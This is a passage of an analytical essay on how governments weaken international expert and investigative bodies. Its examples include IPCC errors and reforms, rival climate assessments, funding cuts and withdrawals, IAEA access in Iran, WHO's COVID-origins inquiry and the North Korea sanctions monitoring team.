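India's government objected to a similar statement in the draft summary, calling it a "very drastic conclusion" that needed a supporting reference or should be deleted. The authors removed the boxes of regional examples and shortened the text. Government review seems to have helped keep a false statement out of this summary, although it has weakened accurate statements in other IPCC summaries.

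Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on a different volume of the assessment, says he sent another warning to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, months before publication, urging him to withdraw the claim. Lal denied receiving the letter, according to a *Daily Mail* article quoted in *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) on Climate Audit, a blog critical of the IPCC.

The IPCC's poor response made the damage worse. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that questioned the alarm about Himalayan glaciers. According to DeSmog's *After All That, The Himalayan Glaciers are Indeed Shrinking*, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called it "voodoo science". The paper made a serious error of its own by suggesting that the glaciers might be responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. But it was right to doubt that the glaciers would disappear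 rapidly, and Pachauri had dismissed a correction from a member government. When the IPCC issued a statement on 20 January 2010, more than a month after the mistake had become widely known, it still did not clearly admit an error or promise a correction.

### What the Dutch review found

The same report said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lay below sea level, but the correct figure is 26 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*. The 55 per cent figure covers all land at risk of flooding, including from rivers. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, had supplied the incorrect wording.

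The Dutch parliament wanted to know whether it could still rely on the IPCC, so the environment minister asked PBL to investigate. PBL had close ties to the IPCC, having contributed authors to its reports and once hosted one of its support offices. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work. PBL invited experts to report errors through a public website and received about 40 submissions, only three of which were relevant to the chapters under review.

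PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) examined 32 conclusions about regional impacts in the IPCC's highest-level summary and found no significant errors in them. It made a small correction to one, which should have said that climate change could expose 90 to 220 million Africans to greater water shortage by 2020, not 75 to 250 million. However, PBL could not adequately trace seven of the 32 to the chapters or the research behind them. It also found a significant error in the chapters, a forecast that anchovy catches off West Africa would fall by 50 to 60 per cent, when the original research had predicted a fall of that size in extreme winds and turbulence.

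Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, thought the review was much harsher than PBL's press release. His view was reasonable, because readers could not check the basis for more than a fifth of the conclusions. All three significant errors also made climate change look worse. PBL found a similar emphasis in the summary, whose authors selected harmful effects because they thought these mattered most to policymakers. The governments had accepted that approach, but the authors never explained it to readers. Three errors are too few to prove that authors checked alarming claims less carefully, but the pattern made it reasonable for critics to ask whether they had.

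### The academies' review and the new rules

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee of twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, interviewed IPCC participants and critics and collected comments from more than 400 people. It published its findings on 30 August. The committee did not reassess climate science.

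The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) calls the IPCC process successful overall but finds that people often ignored its rules. Authors were supposed to check unpublished sources and label them in the references, but few were labeled. Drafts of the 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, more than authors could answer thoughtfully. Each chapter had review editors who were supposed to make sure that authors dealt with serious objections, but they did not do this in the glacier case. The council's committee wanted review editors to pick out the most important criticisms and require detailed answers.

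The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC also criticized how authors described uncertainty, a problem that went beyond the error about Himalayan glaciers. In the summary on impacts, authors had expressed "high confidence" in some statements that had little evidence behind them and in others that were so vague they were almost impossible to disprove. A statement that climate change will affect some farmers somewhere, for example, deserves high confidence but is of little use to a government.

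The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy. Newspapers had accused Pachauri of profiting from advice to banks and energy companies. Accountants found that the fees had gone to the non-profit institute he ran, and the *Sunday Telegraph* apologised. With a policy and public disclosures in place, he might have answered the charge quickly.

Governments agreed most of the changes between October 2010 and late 2011:

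- Anyone can report a possible error, and the IPCC has a set procedure for deciding whether to correct it.
- Authors and senior officials have to disclose financial and other interests, and a committee considers possible conflicts.
- Authors can still use reports that have not gone through peer review, but the rules exclude blogs and treat newspapers and magazines as generally unsuitable sources.
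- Authors rate their confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and use numerical probabilities only when they have enough evidence.
- An executive committee can act between the governments' meetings.

The rule on magazines would have excluded the *Down to Earth* article but not necessarily the WWF report, so authors still have to read what they cite. Such a rule is still needed. Edwards reports in *Peer Review* that some reviewers of the IPCC's sixth assessment asked the authors to consider blogs and personal "audits" of published research.

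The reforms did not establish independent review. Shapiro's committee had pointed out that the people in charge of a report also chose its review editors, and IPCC working groups still choose their own. No error has since caused the IPCC as much trouble as the glacier date. That is encouraging, but it may partly reflect less press interest.

### How far public trust fell

The best-known study of the emails' effect, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013), compared national surveys of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010. Over that period, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from a little over 80 per cent to 74 per cent. Both falls are too large to be explained by sampling error.

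The emails cannot explain the whole change. Fewer than a third of the people in the second survey had heard about them, and only about half of those said the story had made them doubt global warming more or trust scientists less. Most who lost trust were politically conservative or strongly individualistic, and many may have been sceptical already. The researchers also considered the recession, a new president, reduced press coverage of climate change and an unusual winter as possible causes, but still concluded that the emails had a significant effect. They also found that Americans trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

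The second survey ended before most coverage of the glacier error appeared, so it provides little evidence on whether a real mistake does more harm than a misread email. A separate survey in January 2010 covered television weather presenters, who explain climate to large audiences. Maibach (2011) found that the emails had weakened their belief in global warming and possibly their trust in climate scientists.

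Belief in global warming among the wider public recovered fairly quickly. In the same series of national surveys, 70 per cent of Americans thought global warming was happening by September 2012, almost as many as in 2008. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) reports a different poll from that December, in which the figure was 78 per cent and the largest increase was among people who distrusted scientists. Those people had probably changed their minds because of the weather, not because the inquiries had restored their trust. The polls are therefore better evidence that belief recovered than that trust did.

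The political effect is harder to measure. Kargel, Cogley and colleagues (2011), in *Himalayan Glaciers*, wrote that the glacier error had helped trigger a worldwide retreat from climate negotiations and might be "one of the more consequential scientific missteps in human history". This seems exaggerated, because the Copenhagen summit had already failed to produce a binding treaty in December 2009, before most politicians had heard of the error. Disputes over money and emission cuts are enough to explain that failure.

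### Rival assessments

Some critics of the IPCC have published rival assessments. S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who had attacked chapter 8 in 1996, founded the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC). The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, published the panel's first report, *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*, in 2008. Later volumes ran to hundreds of pages and copied the IPCC's format, with lead authors and a summary for policymakers.

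The name and format of the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC) suggested that it was comparable to the IPCC and had reached opposite conclusions. But governments did not nominate its authors, and outside experts could not comment on its drafts through an open review like the IPCC's. Its supporters answered that the governments behind the IPCC had an interest in finding a problem that needed government action. That is a fair reason to want a second opinion, but it does not justify trusting a panel that had picked its members from one side of the argument.

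In 2013 an arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a translation of some NIPCC work, and Heartland presented this as support for its views. The academy denied any endorsement, and Heartland apologised.

The NIPCC never had much influence on governments, but in 2025 the US government used a similar method. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers for a Climate Working Group shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next official US climate assessment. The five were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all long-standing critics of mainstream assessments. McKitrick had co-written one of the papers that Jones wanted to keep out of the IPCC report.

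In July 2025 the department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the damage was probably smaller than most scientists believed. Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cited it to justify a plan to repeal the "endangerment finding" (*New York Times*, extracted in International District Energy Association, 2026). The 2009 finding is the legal basis for American rules on greenhouse gases.

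More than 85 climate researchers replied in September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of selecting favourable evidence and misrepresenting some of the studies it cited. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined the evidence separately that month and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later research had strengthened it.

The five authors had some reason to feel that official assessments neglected their views. Christy had told the InterAcademy Council in 2010 that lead authors did not always cite positions they disagreed with, and its committee recommended that they document the full range of scientific views. But a group made up only of critics also neglects opposing views. Wright said he wanted debate and invited public comments, but the EPA had used the report in its proposal before scientists had time to respond.

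The group also operated illegally. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside groups that advise US agencies to meet in public and represent a balance of views. The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, and Wright dissolved the group in September.

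Later that month, Judge William Young held that the Act applied but refused an immediate injunction, as Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025) reports. According to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, the government then stopped disputing that it had broken the law, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records. On 30 January 2026, he ruled that the violations were "established as a matter of law", as quoted by *New York Times* reporter Friedman.

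The ruling was about how the department set up and ran the group, not whether the group's science was right. Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco* adds that Young found no persuasive evidence of a violation by anyone outside the Energy Department, so the EPA was free to continue. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, relying mainly on its interpretation of the Clean Air Act and not on the group's scientific claims.

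## Withholding money, participation and evidence

In 2025, while the US government was setting up its rival to the IPCC's assessments, it stopped contributing to the IPCC and attending its meetings. Any state can weaken an expert body by refusing to pay, take part or hand over evidence, and it needs neither a veto nor other states' agreement to do so. The state can cite a tight budget or a security risk, and sometimes that will be the real reason.

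### The IPCC's voluntary fund

Most of the money in the IPCC's voluntary trust fund helps people from developing countries attend meetings, so a shortage makes it harder for the IPCC to address the complaint from India and others that it neglects their experts.

Between 1989 and June 2025 the IPCC's fund took in 177 million Swiss francs (a franc is worth somewhat more than a dollar), according to IPCC (2025). The United States gave 53 million, or 30 per cent. The European Union and the secretariat of the UN climate treaty came next with about 12.5 million each, followed by Germany with 12.1 million and France with 11.3 million. Japan gave 6 million, plus 28 million, listed separately, for a unit that develops methods of counting national emissions. China gave 285,000 francs, and Saudi Arabia gave 16,500, all of it before 2010. These two countries have often fought to soften the IPCC's wording,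 but they have almost no money to withhold, so the financial risk comes from large donors that might stop contributing.

In 2017, when Donald Trump first became president, the American contribution fell from almost 2 million francs to nothing, and other donors raised theirs. The table gives the main changes in thousands of francs.

| Contributor | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,964 | 0 |
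| United Kingdom | 139 | 597 |
| Norway | 58 | 455 |
| Sweden | 80 | 393 |
| Switzerland | 100 | 365 |
| European Union | 137 | 286 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 163 |
| All contributors | 4,383 | 4,622 |

The recorded total rose, but the accounts include some pledges in the year a government made them. About half of the British sum, for example, arrived in 2018 and 2019, so the IPCC received less cash in 2017 than the table suggests. Still, a few supporters could cover most of the loss because the amounts were small for a rich government. The United States began paying again in 2018 and gave 1.4 million francs in 2024.

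The United States gave nothing in 2025, and this time other donors did not fill the gap. Preliminary figures in IPCC (2026) show that the fund received 3.8 million francs that year and spent 6.9 million, so its cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. Income was about 1.5 million lower than in 2024, almost exactly the size of the missing American contribution. But income had already fallen by 3.5 million in 2024, mainly because the accounts recorded 3.1 million from the European Union in 2023 and only 40,000 in 2024. An American contribution at the 2024 level would have covered less than half of the 2025 deficit.

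The IPCC's secretariat expects the money to run out by the end of 2028 if contributions stay at the 2025 level and the IPCC spends as planned, including 8.8 million francs in 2026. The fund would survive if the IPCC held every meeting online from 2027 and stopped translating its reports, but without translations the reports would be harder to use in many of the countries that already feel left out.

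The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, was calmer, saying in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the money should last through 2029 except in some of the worst cases. This seems too optimistic, since the secretariat's forecast for 2028 assumes only that donors do what they did in 2025. According to the Pacific news agency PINA, an IPCC official said in June 2026 that only 19 per cent of the year's approved budget had arrived. That is less alarming than it sounds, because 19 per cent of roughly 9 million francs would be about 1.7 million, more than the IPCC had received by the end of June 2025.

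Governments can also stop the IPCC from spending money it already has, because they approve its budget by consensus. At Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed to agree on either the budget or the timetable for the next reports, and Skea suspended the session, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The disputes are linked because the timetable determines which meetings the IPCC has to pay for each year. Governments met again online in December and approved a budget for 2027 less than four weeks before the old one expired. They put off the decision on the timetable until March 2027.

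Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate science, called the panel's announcement of the deal "misleading", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions". In a dispute like this, a government that has never given the IPCC money has as much power as its largest donor.

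### Unpaid dues at the UN

UN members must pay towards the organisation's regular budget, which funds its human rights investigations. The General Assembly sets each country's share, mainly according to the size of its economy. Ellmers writes in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* that the United States owes 22 per cent and China 20 per cent. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it would stop funding many UN bodies, Secretary-General António Guterres replied that payments to the regular budget were a legal obligation under the UN Charter, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. However, the UN cannot force members to pay. Its main penalty is to take away a member's vote in the General Assembly once the member owes two years' dues.

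Compulsory dues should be safer than voluntary contributions, but they are harder to replace. The American share of the UN's regular budget is more than $700 million a year, hundreds of times what the United States used to give the IPCC. Other governments are also reluctant to pay a debt that is legally another country's. For 2025, 151 of the 193 members paid in full, and the United States accounted for about 95 per cent of what the UN was owed.

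China pays in full, but often late. Its 2024 payment arrived at the end of December, leaving the UN almost no time to spend it. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, in *UN Member Countries Should Resist Defunding Human Rights* (2023), blamed late payment by China and the United States for part of a UN-wide hiring freeze. It also gave ordinary reasons for the American delay, including the US fiscal calendar and Congress's failure to pass a full budget. Late payment is therefore weak evidence of hostility, although it does the same damage whether or not it is deliberate.

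A UN rule makes the shortage worse. If the UN spends less than its approved budget, it must credit the difference to its members, even if some of them never paid. Suppose the budget is $1 billion, members pay only $800 million and the UN spends $900 million by drawing on reserves. It then owes its members $100 million that it never received. A member that pays late can therefore help cause the underspending and then receive part of the refund. In early 2026 the UN had to return $227 million that it had never received, and Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

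*UN financial crisis*, by the Geneva campaign group International Service for Human Rights, collects UN statements on how the UN's shortage of money affected investigations. By December 2025, hiring restrictions had left investigative bodies with only 50 to 60 per cent of their staff. New investigations suffered most because they had no staff when the hiring freeze began. In 2025 the UN's human rights office could not support the start of an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in February 2026 it expected the inquiry to have at most 60 per cent of its staff.

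The commission investigating Israel and the Palestinian territories never produced the reports on arms transfers to Israel and on Israeli settlements that the Human Rights Council had requested. The Council postponed both once, and their mandates then expired. The United States is Israel's main arms supplier and the UN's main debtor, so it benefited from the absence of the arms report. But the funding shortage also crippled the Congo inquiry, in which the United States had no comparable interest. There is no good evidence that it withheld its dues to stop either inquiry.

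### Budget attacks on named investigations

China and Russia have attacked particular investigations more directly. The 47-member Human Rights Council in Geneva creates investigations, but the General Assembly's Fifth Committee in New York, where all UN members sit, must approve the money. A smaller group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, recommends how much to spend. Its advice is not binding, but governments often accept it as a compromise.

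In *How States try to defund human rights at the UN*, which draws on interviews and on data from 2019 to 2024, ISHR accuses China and Russia of leading a coordinated effort to cut human rights funding in these committees. ISHR campaigns for the bodies that would lose the money, and outsiders cannot check its interviews, but several of the proposals are public. According to Global Issues' *China and Russia Fail to Defund UN Human Rights Work* (2023), the advisory committee once recommended cuts that would have halved the staff and budget of an inquiry into Iran. The inquiry would have kept its mandate but had too few people to interview witnesses and check their accounts. Governments rejected the recommendations.

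Governments have also tried to cut all funding for particular investigations, but ISHR's *Defunding human rights* reports that none of these attempts succeeded between 2018 and 2024. During the talks on the 2026 budget, a group led by Russia and China introduced a motion to defund 18 Human Rights Council resolutions, according to ISHR's *UN80 reform states endorse slashing of human rights budget*. The resolutions concerned investigations of Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Eritrea, Venezuela, Nicaragua, Belarus, Russia and the war in Ukraine. A broad majority rejected the motion.

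Russia and China have long argued that the Council should not investigate a country without its consent, and that it chooses its targets selectively. Human Rights Watch answers that the Fifth Committee's job is to fund what other UN bodies have approved, not to reconsider those decisions. That is how the system normally works, though a government could reasonably reply that all members should have a say in what they pay for. The motion's choice of countries is a stronger reason to doubt the stated principle. ISHR's list of the countries it covers includes Russia but not Israel, which also rejects the inquiry into its conduct.

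Failed motions may still have an effect. ISHR thinks the 2025 proposals pushed negotiators towards the advisory committee's smaller cuts, according to Democracy Without Borders. This is plausible, because an extreme demand can make a moderate cut look like a compromise, but the UN was so short of cash that governments might have accepted them anyway. Governments reduced the new posts for an investigation of Afghanistan from 14 to 10 on the committee's recommendation.

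The 2026 budget also removed 117 posts from the UN's human rights office. Nearly all were vacant because unpaid dues had led to the hiring freeze, and governments then saved money by abolishing them. The cuts don't match Chinese or Russian preferences very closely. They removed three of the four new posts for work on economic and social rights, a subject that China promotes at the Council. A general shortage of money therefore seems to explain most of the losses, and it has done more harm to investigations than the motions aimed at them by name. A large member can cause such a shortage by not paying its dues, without the majority that a motion needs.

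### What leaving the IPCC means

The IPCC's session in Hangzhou in February 2025 was the first the United States had missed since the organisation's founding in 1988. American officials did not receive permission to attend. Around the same time, NASA ended its contract to run the support unit for Working Group III, which covers reducing emissions. It also abolished the post of its chief scientist, Kate Calvin, who co-chairs the group. These details come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. A support unit organises meetings, manages drafts and answers authors' questions, so its loss could have slowed the group's report a good deal.

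Other governments helped keep the unit running in Malaysia, the other co-chair's country. The IPCC's revised 2025 budget included about 900,000 francs for it from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The American money dated from 2023 and 2024, under the previous president.

The United States missed the next session too, in Lima in October 2025. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, all listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). He said belonging to them was contrary to American interests. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty. Neither pointed to an error in the IPCC's work. The administration also voted in the General Assembly against the UN's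 new scientific panel on AI.

The order defines withdrawal only for UN bodies, as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits, but it lists the IPCC among the non-UN organisations. The IPCC has no procedure for leaving either. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and the United States still belongs to both, so a future American government could return by sending a delegation to the next session. By contrast, leaving the UN climate treaty, which is also on the list, takes a year's written notice, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

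For now, withdrawal means that the United States sends no money, delegates or nominations, and cannot object to lines in the summaries. A government that mainly wanted weaker reports would do better to attend, as Saudi Arabia does. However, an absent government never approves the text, so it can reject the findings later without contradicting itself.

American scientists still take part. Universities and other organisations nominated them in place of the government, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at US institutions across the three main reports. Gabi Hegerl, a climate scientist at the University of Edinburgh who has worked on several IPCC reports, said that American influence had nevertheless declined. Governments usually pay for their own authors' travel, so a group of universities, the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, has been raising money to replace this support, with help from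 philanthropies. The arrangement depends on private donors renewing their support for several years. Private money can replace government support in this case because IPCC authors need little more than published research and travel funding, but it could not replace the government permission an inspector might need to enter a site.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Like most states, Iran has a binding agreement with the agency that requires it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors.

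On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work at three sites, mostly before the mid-2000s, and had not explained it properly. A second report that day put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at more than 400 kilograms. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and enriching it to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach that level. On 12 June the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

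Iran's parliament voted three days later to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law on 2 July. The agency then withdrew its inspectors. Iranian officials said the agency's reports had given Israel a pretext for war. They pointed out that its head, Rafael Grossi, had said during the fighting that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and they asked why he had not said so earlier.

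The agency had made a similar statement on 31 May, reporting that it had no credible indications that a secret weapons programme of the kind it described was still under way. The report also did not cause the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024, more than six months earlier. Israel did use the size of the uranium stock to justify the war, so the agency's work was politically useful to it. But an inspectorate cannot withhold accurate figures because a government might misuse them, or it would have nothing to report in the cases that matter most.

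Iran's other worry, that inspections could help an attacker, is harder to dismiss, because inspectors learn where nuclear material is and who works with it. Iran accused the agency of leaking such information to Israel but never proved it. The suspicion isn't absurd, since the United States had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM. Bombed buildings are also dangerous to enter. These are good reasons to negotiate special procedures, and Iran and the agency agreed on some in Cairo that September. Iran abandoned the agreement in November, after UN sanctions had returned and the Board had demanded information about the uranium.

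In September 2026 Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, The National reported. This was slightly too broad, because inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power station in August 2025 and later visited some other undamaged facilities. But they had not been able to check the bombed sites, where much of the highly enriched uranium was supposed to be.

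The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium when Israel attacked, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Because Iran refused inspections, the agency could not tell whether the uranium lay under rubble or in a new hiding place. It has therefore neither found a diversion nor ruled one out, so Iran's defenders and opponents can both cite it accurately to support their case.

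Iran was legally obliged to cooperate, so the agency could still report the lack of access as a breach without knowing what had happened to the uranium. On 9 September 2026 its Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The referral did not help the inspectors gain access to the bombed sites, because Russia and China were already protecting Iran in the Council by keeping the sanctions panel empty.

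### The missing data on COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less power over China. In 2021, a joint team of Chinese and international scientists called a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" cause of the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. China then rejected his plan for a second phase of research that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Later that year, the WHO created an expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose tasks included examining how the pandemic began.

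SAGO published its report on 27 June 2025. It concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. But it had asked China for several kinds of information that it did not receive:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from people who caught the virus early in the pandemic
- details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- records of the research and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

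The sequences could show how many times the virus had entered the human population and how early it was spreading. Infected animals at a market, for example, would explain two separate introductions more easily than one accident would. The market records could help researchers trace the animals to farms and test for related viruses. The laboratory records could show whether anyone had worked with a close relative of the virus or fallen ill before the first known cases. SAGO said that without the laboratory records it could neither properly investigate a laboratory accident nor rule one out.

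In 2023, Chinese researchers put genetic data from swabs of the Huanan market in Wuhan on an international database. Scientists elsewhere found that some swabs containing the COVID-19 virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The data were then removed from public view at the Chinese researchers' request. They did not prove that any animal had been infected, but they were relevant evidence, and the WHO had not received them even though the swabs were three years old.

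China says it has shared its information openly and that investigators should now look at other countries, including the United States. It could also have had an ordinary reason to protect patients' records, but SAGO's requests for market and laboratory records would not have required it to identify patients, and researchers can often remove names from genetic data. The refusal is not evidence for a laboratory accident in particular, because much of the missing material concerned animals, and a government might want to hide a badly regulated wildlife trade as much as a laboratory failure.

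Western governments withheld material too. The CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service had both leaned towards a laboratory origin, the CIA with low confidence, but SAGO did not have the secret reports behind those judgements.

The lack of data also divided the experts. One of SAGO's 27 members resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names from the report. Tedros said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration. SAGO had worked for more than three years, and a reader who wanted an answer could easily conclude that the WHO had failed to provide one.

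When the US completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026, its health department listed SAGO's report on the origins of Covid-19 among the organisation's failures. It complained that the report had rejected the idea that scientists created the virus, even though China had refused to supply early sequences and laboratory records. SAGO had found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation, but it had left open a laboratory accident involving a natural virus, the possibility on which the missing records might have shed most light. The department blamed the WHO for this gap in the evidence, although SAGO had reported it publicly and the WHO had no power to make China release the records.

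## Replacement bodies and protective rules

Governments that want an investigation to continue after a veto have to move it somewhere the veto does not apply. After Russia ended the Syria inquiry in 2017, the inquiry's supporters created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) at the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can make decisions. After Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024, eleven governments set up their own monitoring team outside any international organisation. Russia has not been able to stop either team, but Syria barred the IIT from the country for years, and some governments doubt that the North Korea team has the authority of a UN panel.

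### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) was formed in October 2024. Its members are the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team consists of officials from these governments, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). At their first meeting, in February 2025, they invited other countries to join, but at the end of October 2026 the team still had eleven members, none from Africa or Latin America.

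| Report | Subject | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Military cooperation between North Korea and Russia | More than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods sent to Russia since September 2023 |
| October 2025 | Cyber theft and IT workers | At least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency stolen from January to September 2025 |
| September 2026 | North Korean workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, earning $450 to $800 million in 2025 |

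The old panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, or about three every two years, so the MSMT has kept up a similar pace. But each MSMT report deals with one main subject, while a typical panel report covered weapons, shipping, oil and finance.

Without Russian and Chinese members, the MSMT can be much blunter than the panel. The panel had stopped short of saying that the containers held arms, but the MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) says so directly. It attributes most of its claims to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state said Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, used public information to estimate 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The state's figure covers more types of ammunition, so both could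 be right, but readers cannot see how the state reached its figure.

The evidence on missiles is better. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, identified missile debris in Ukraine as North Korean. Some parts carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. Russia and North Korea also confirmed in April 2025 that North Korean troops had gone to Russia, as the report describes.

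38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) predicted that some members might go easy on China to protect their trade with it. There is little sign of this so far, though omissions would be hard to detect. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) says North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money, and the third report places most of the workers in China.

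The same article noted that Russian and Chinese experts had at least challenged the panel's claims, which made the agreed findings stronger. Nobody in the MSMT has a similar reason to object. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) praised the detail in the MSMT's second report but said that it blurred the difference between hackers and IT workers who mainly earn wages, and that it listed many laundering methods without showing how they connected.

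The second report also relied on help from six companies and deliberately omitted any assessment of individual companies' compliance with the rules. The old panel, by contrast, had been willing to name SWIFT, the bank messaging network. One of the six companies, Upwork, runs a marketplace for freelance work, the kind of service North Korean IT workers use to find jobs. Such companies have useful data, but they have an interest in how a report describes their industry.

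North Korea's UN mission called the activities of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) illegal and said its members had "recklessly formed" it outside the UN (Kim, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). In September 2026 the North Korean government called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). It also said that no third party may investigate its dealings with other countries, and it denied that the UN sanctions were legitimate (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026). Because North Korea rejects the UN resolutions themselves, it would not accept the MSMT even with a UN mandate, so the lack of one is probably not its main objection.

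Other governments' doubts about the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) matter more. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) says some Council members seem to feel the MSMT has less authority than a Council-mandated body. It suggests the team could gain credibility by adding members and explaining more about how it works. Aaron Arnold, the former panel member, warned in RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024) that the doubters would probably include the states most at risk of exposure. In FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, the team's members asked the Council to restore the old panel "in the same strength and structure". They apparently value UN authority enough to accept the return of Russian and Chinese experts.

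Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, disagrees. In 38 North he argued that deadlock and timidity had made independent monitoring impossible at the UN, and that a body elsewhere could choose investigators for their skill rather than their nationality. Governments might also share better intelligence if no hostile expert could suppress it. He accepted that nobody would have to cooperate with such a body. It would also need expensive lawyers, because UN status had largely protected the panel from lawsuits by the companies it named. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who left the panel before he joined, told Wit that any body outside the UN would lack the necessary credibility, legal authority and impartiality.

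Penton-Voak proposed independent investigators, preferably inside an international organisation other than the UN. Governments instead created the MSMT, a team of their own officials, so it does not really test his proposal. Kleine-Ahlbrandt's concern about impartiality applies more strongly to the MSMT than to the body Penton-Voak proposed.

The reports have had some effect. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026) says that new sanctions from the European Union, Australia and the United States in October 2026 built on them. The UN committee, by contrast, had long since stopped acting on the panel's advice about enforcement. Still, Australia, the United States and four EU countries belong to the MSMT, and they might have imposed the sanctions based on their own intelligence. It would be better evidence of influence if a government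 outside the group sent workers home because of the third report.

### The IIT's creation and record

Before June 2018, the OPCW could say whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but not who had used them. Britain and 30 supporting countries proposed changing this at a special session of the member states. Opponents offered five amendments, which all failed. The proposal then passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

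The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. It received 82 votes in favour, so 42 votes against would have defeated it. Opponents could have reached that number if most of the 26 abstaining states had joined them.

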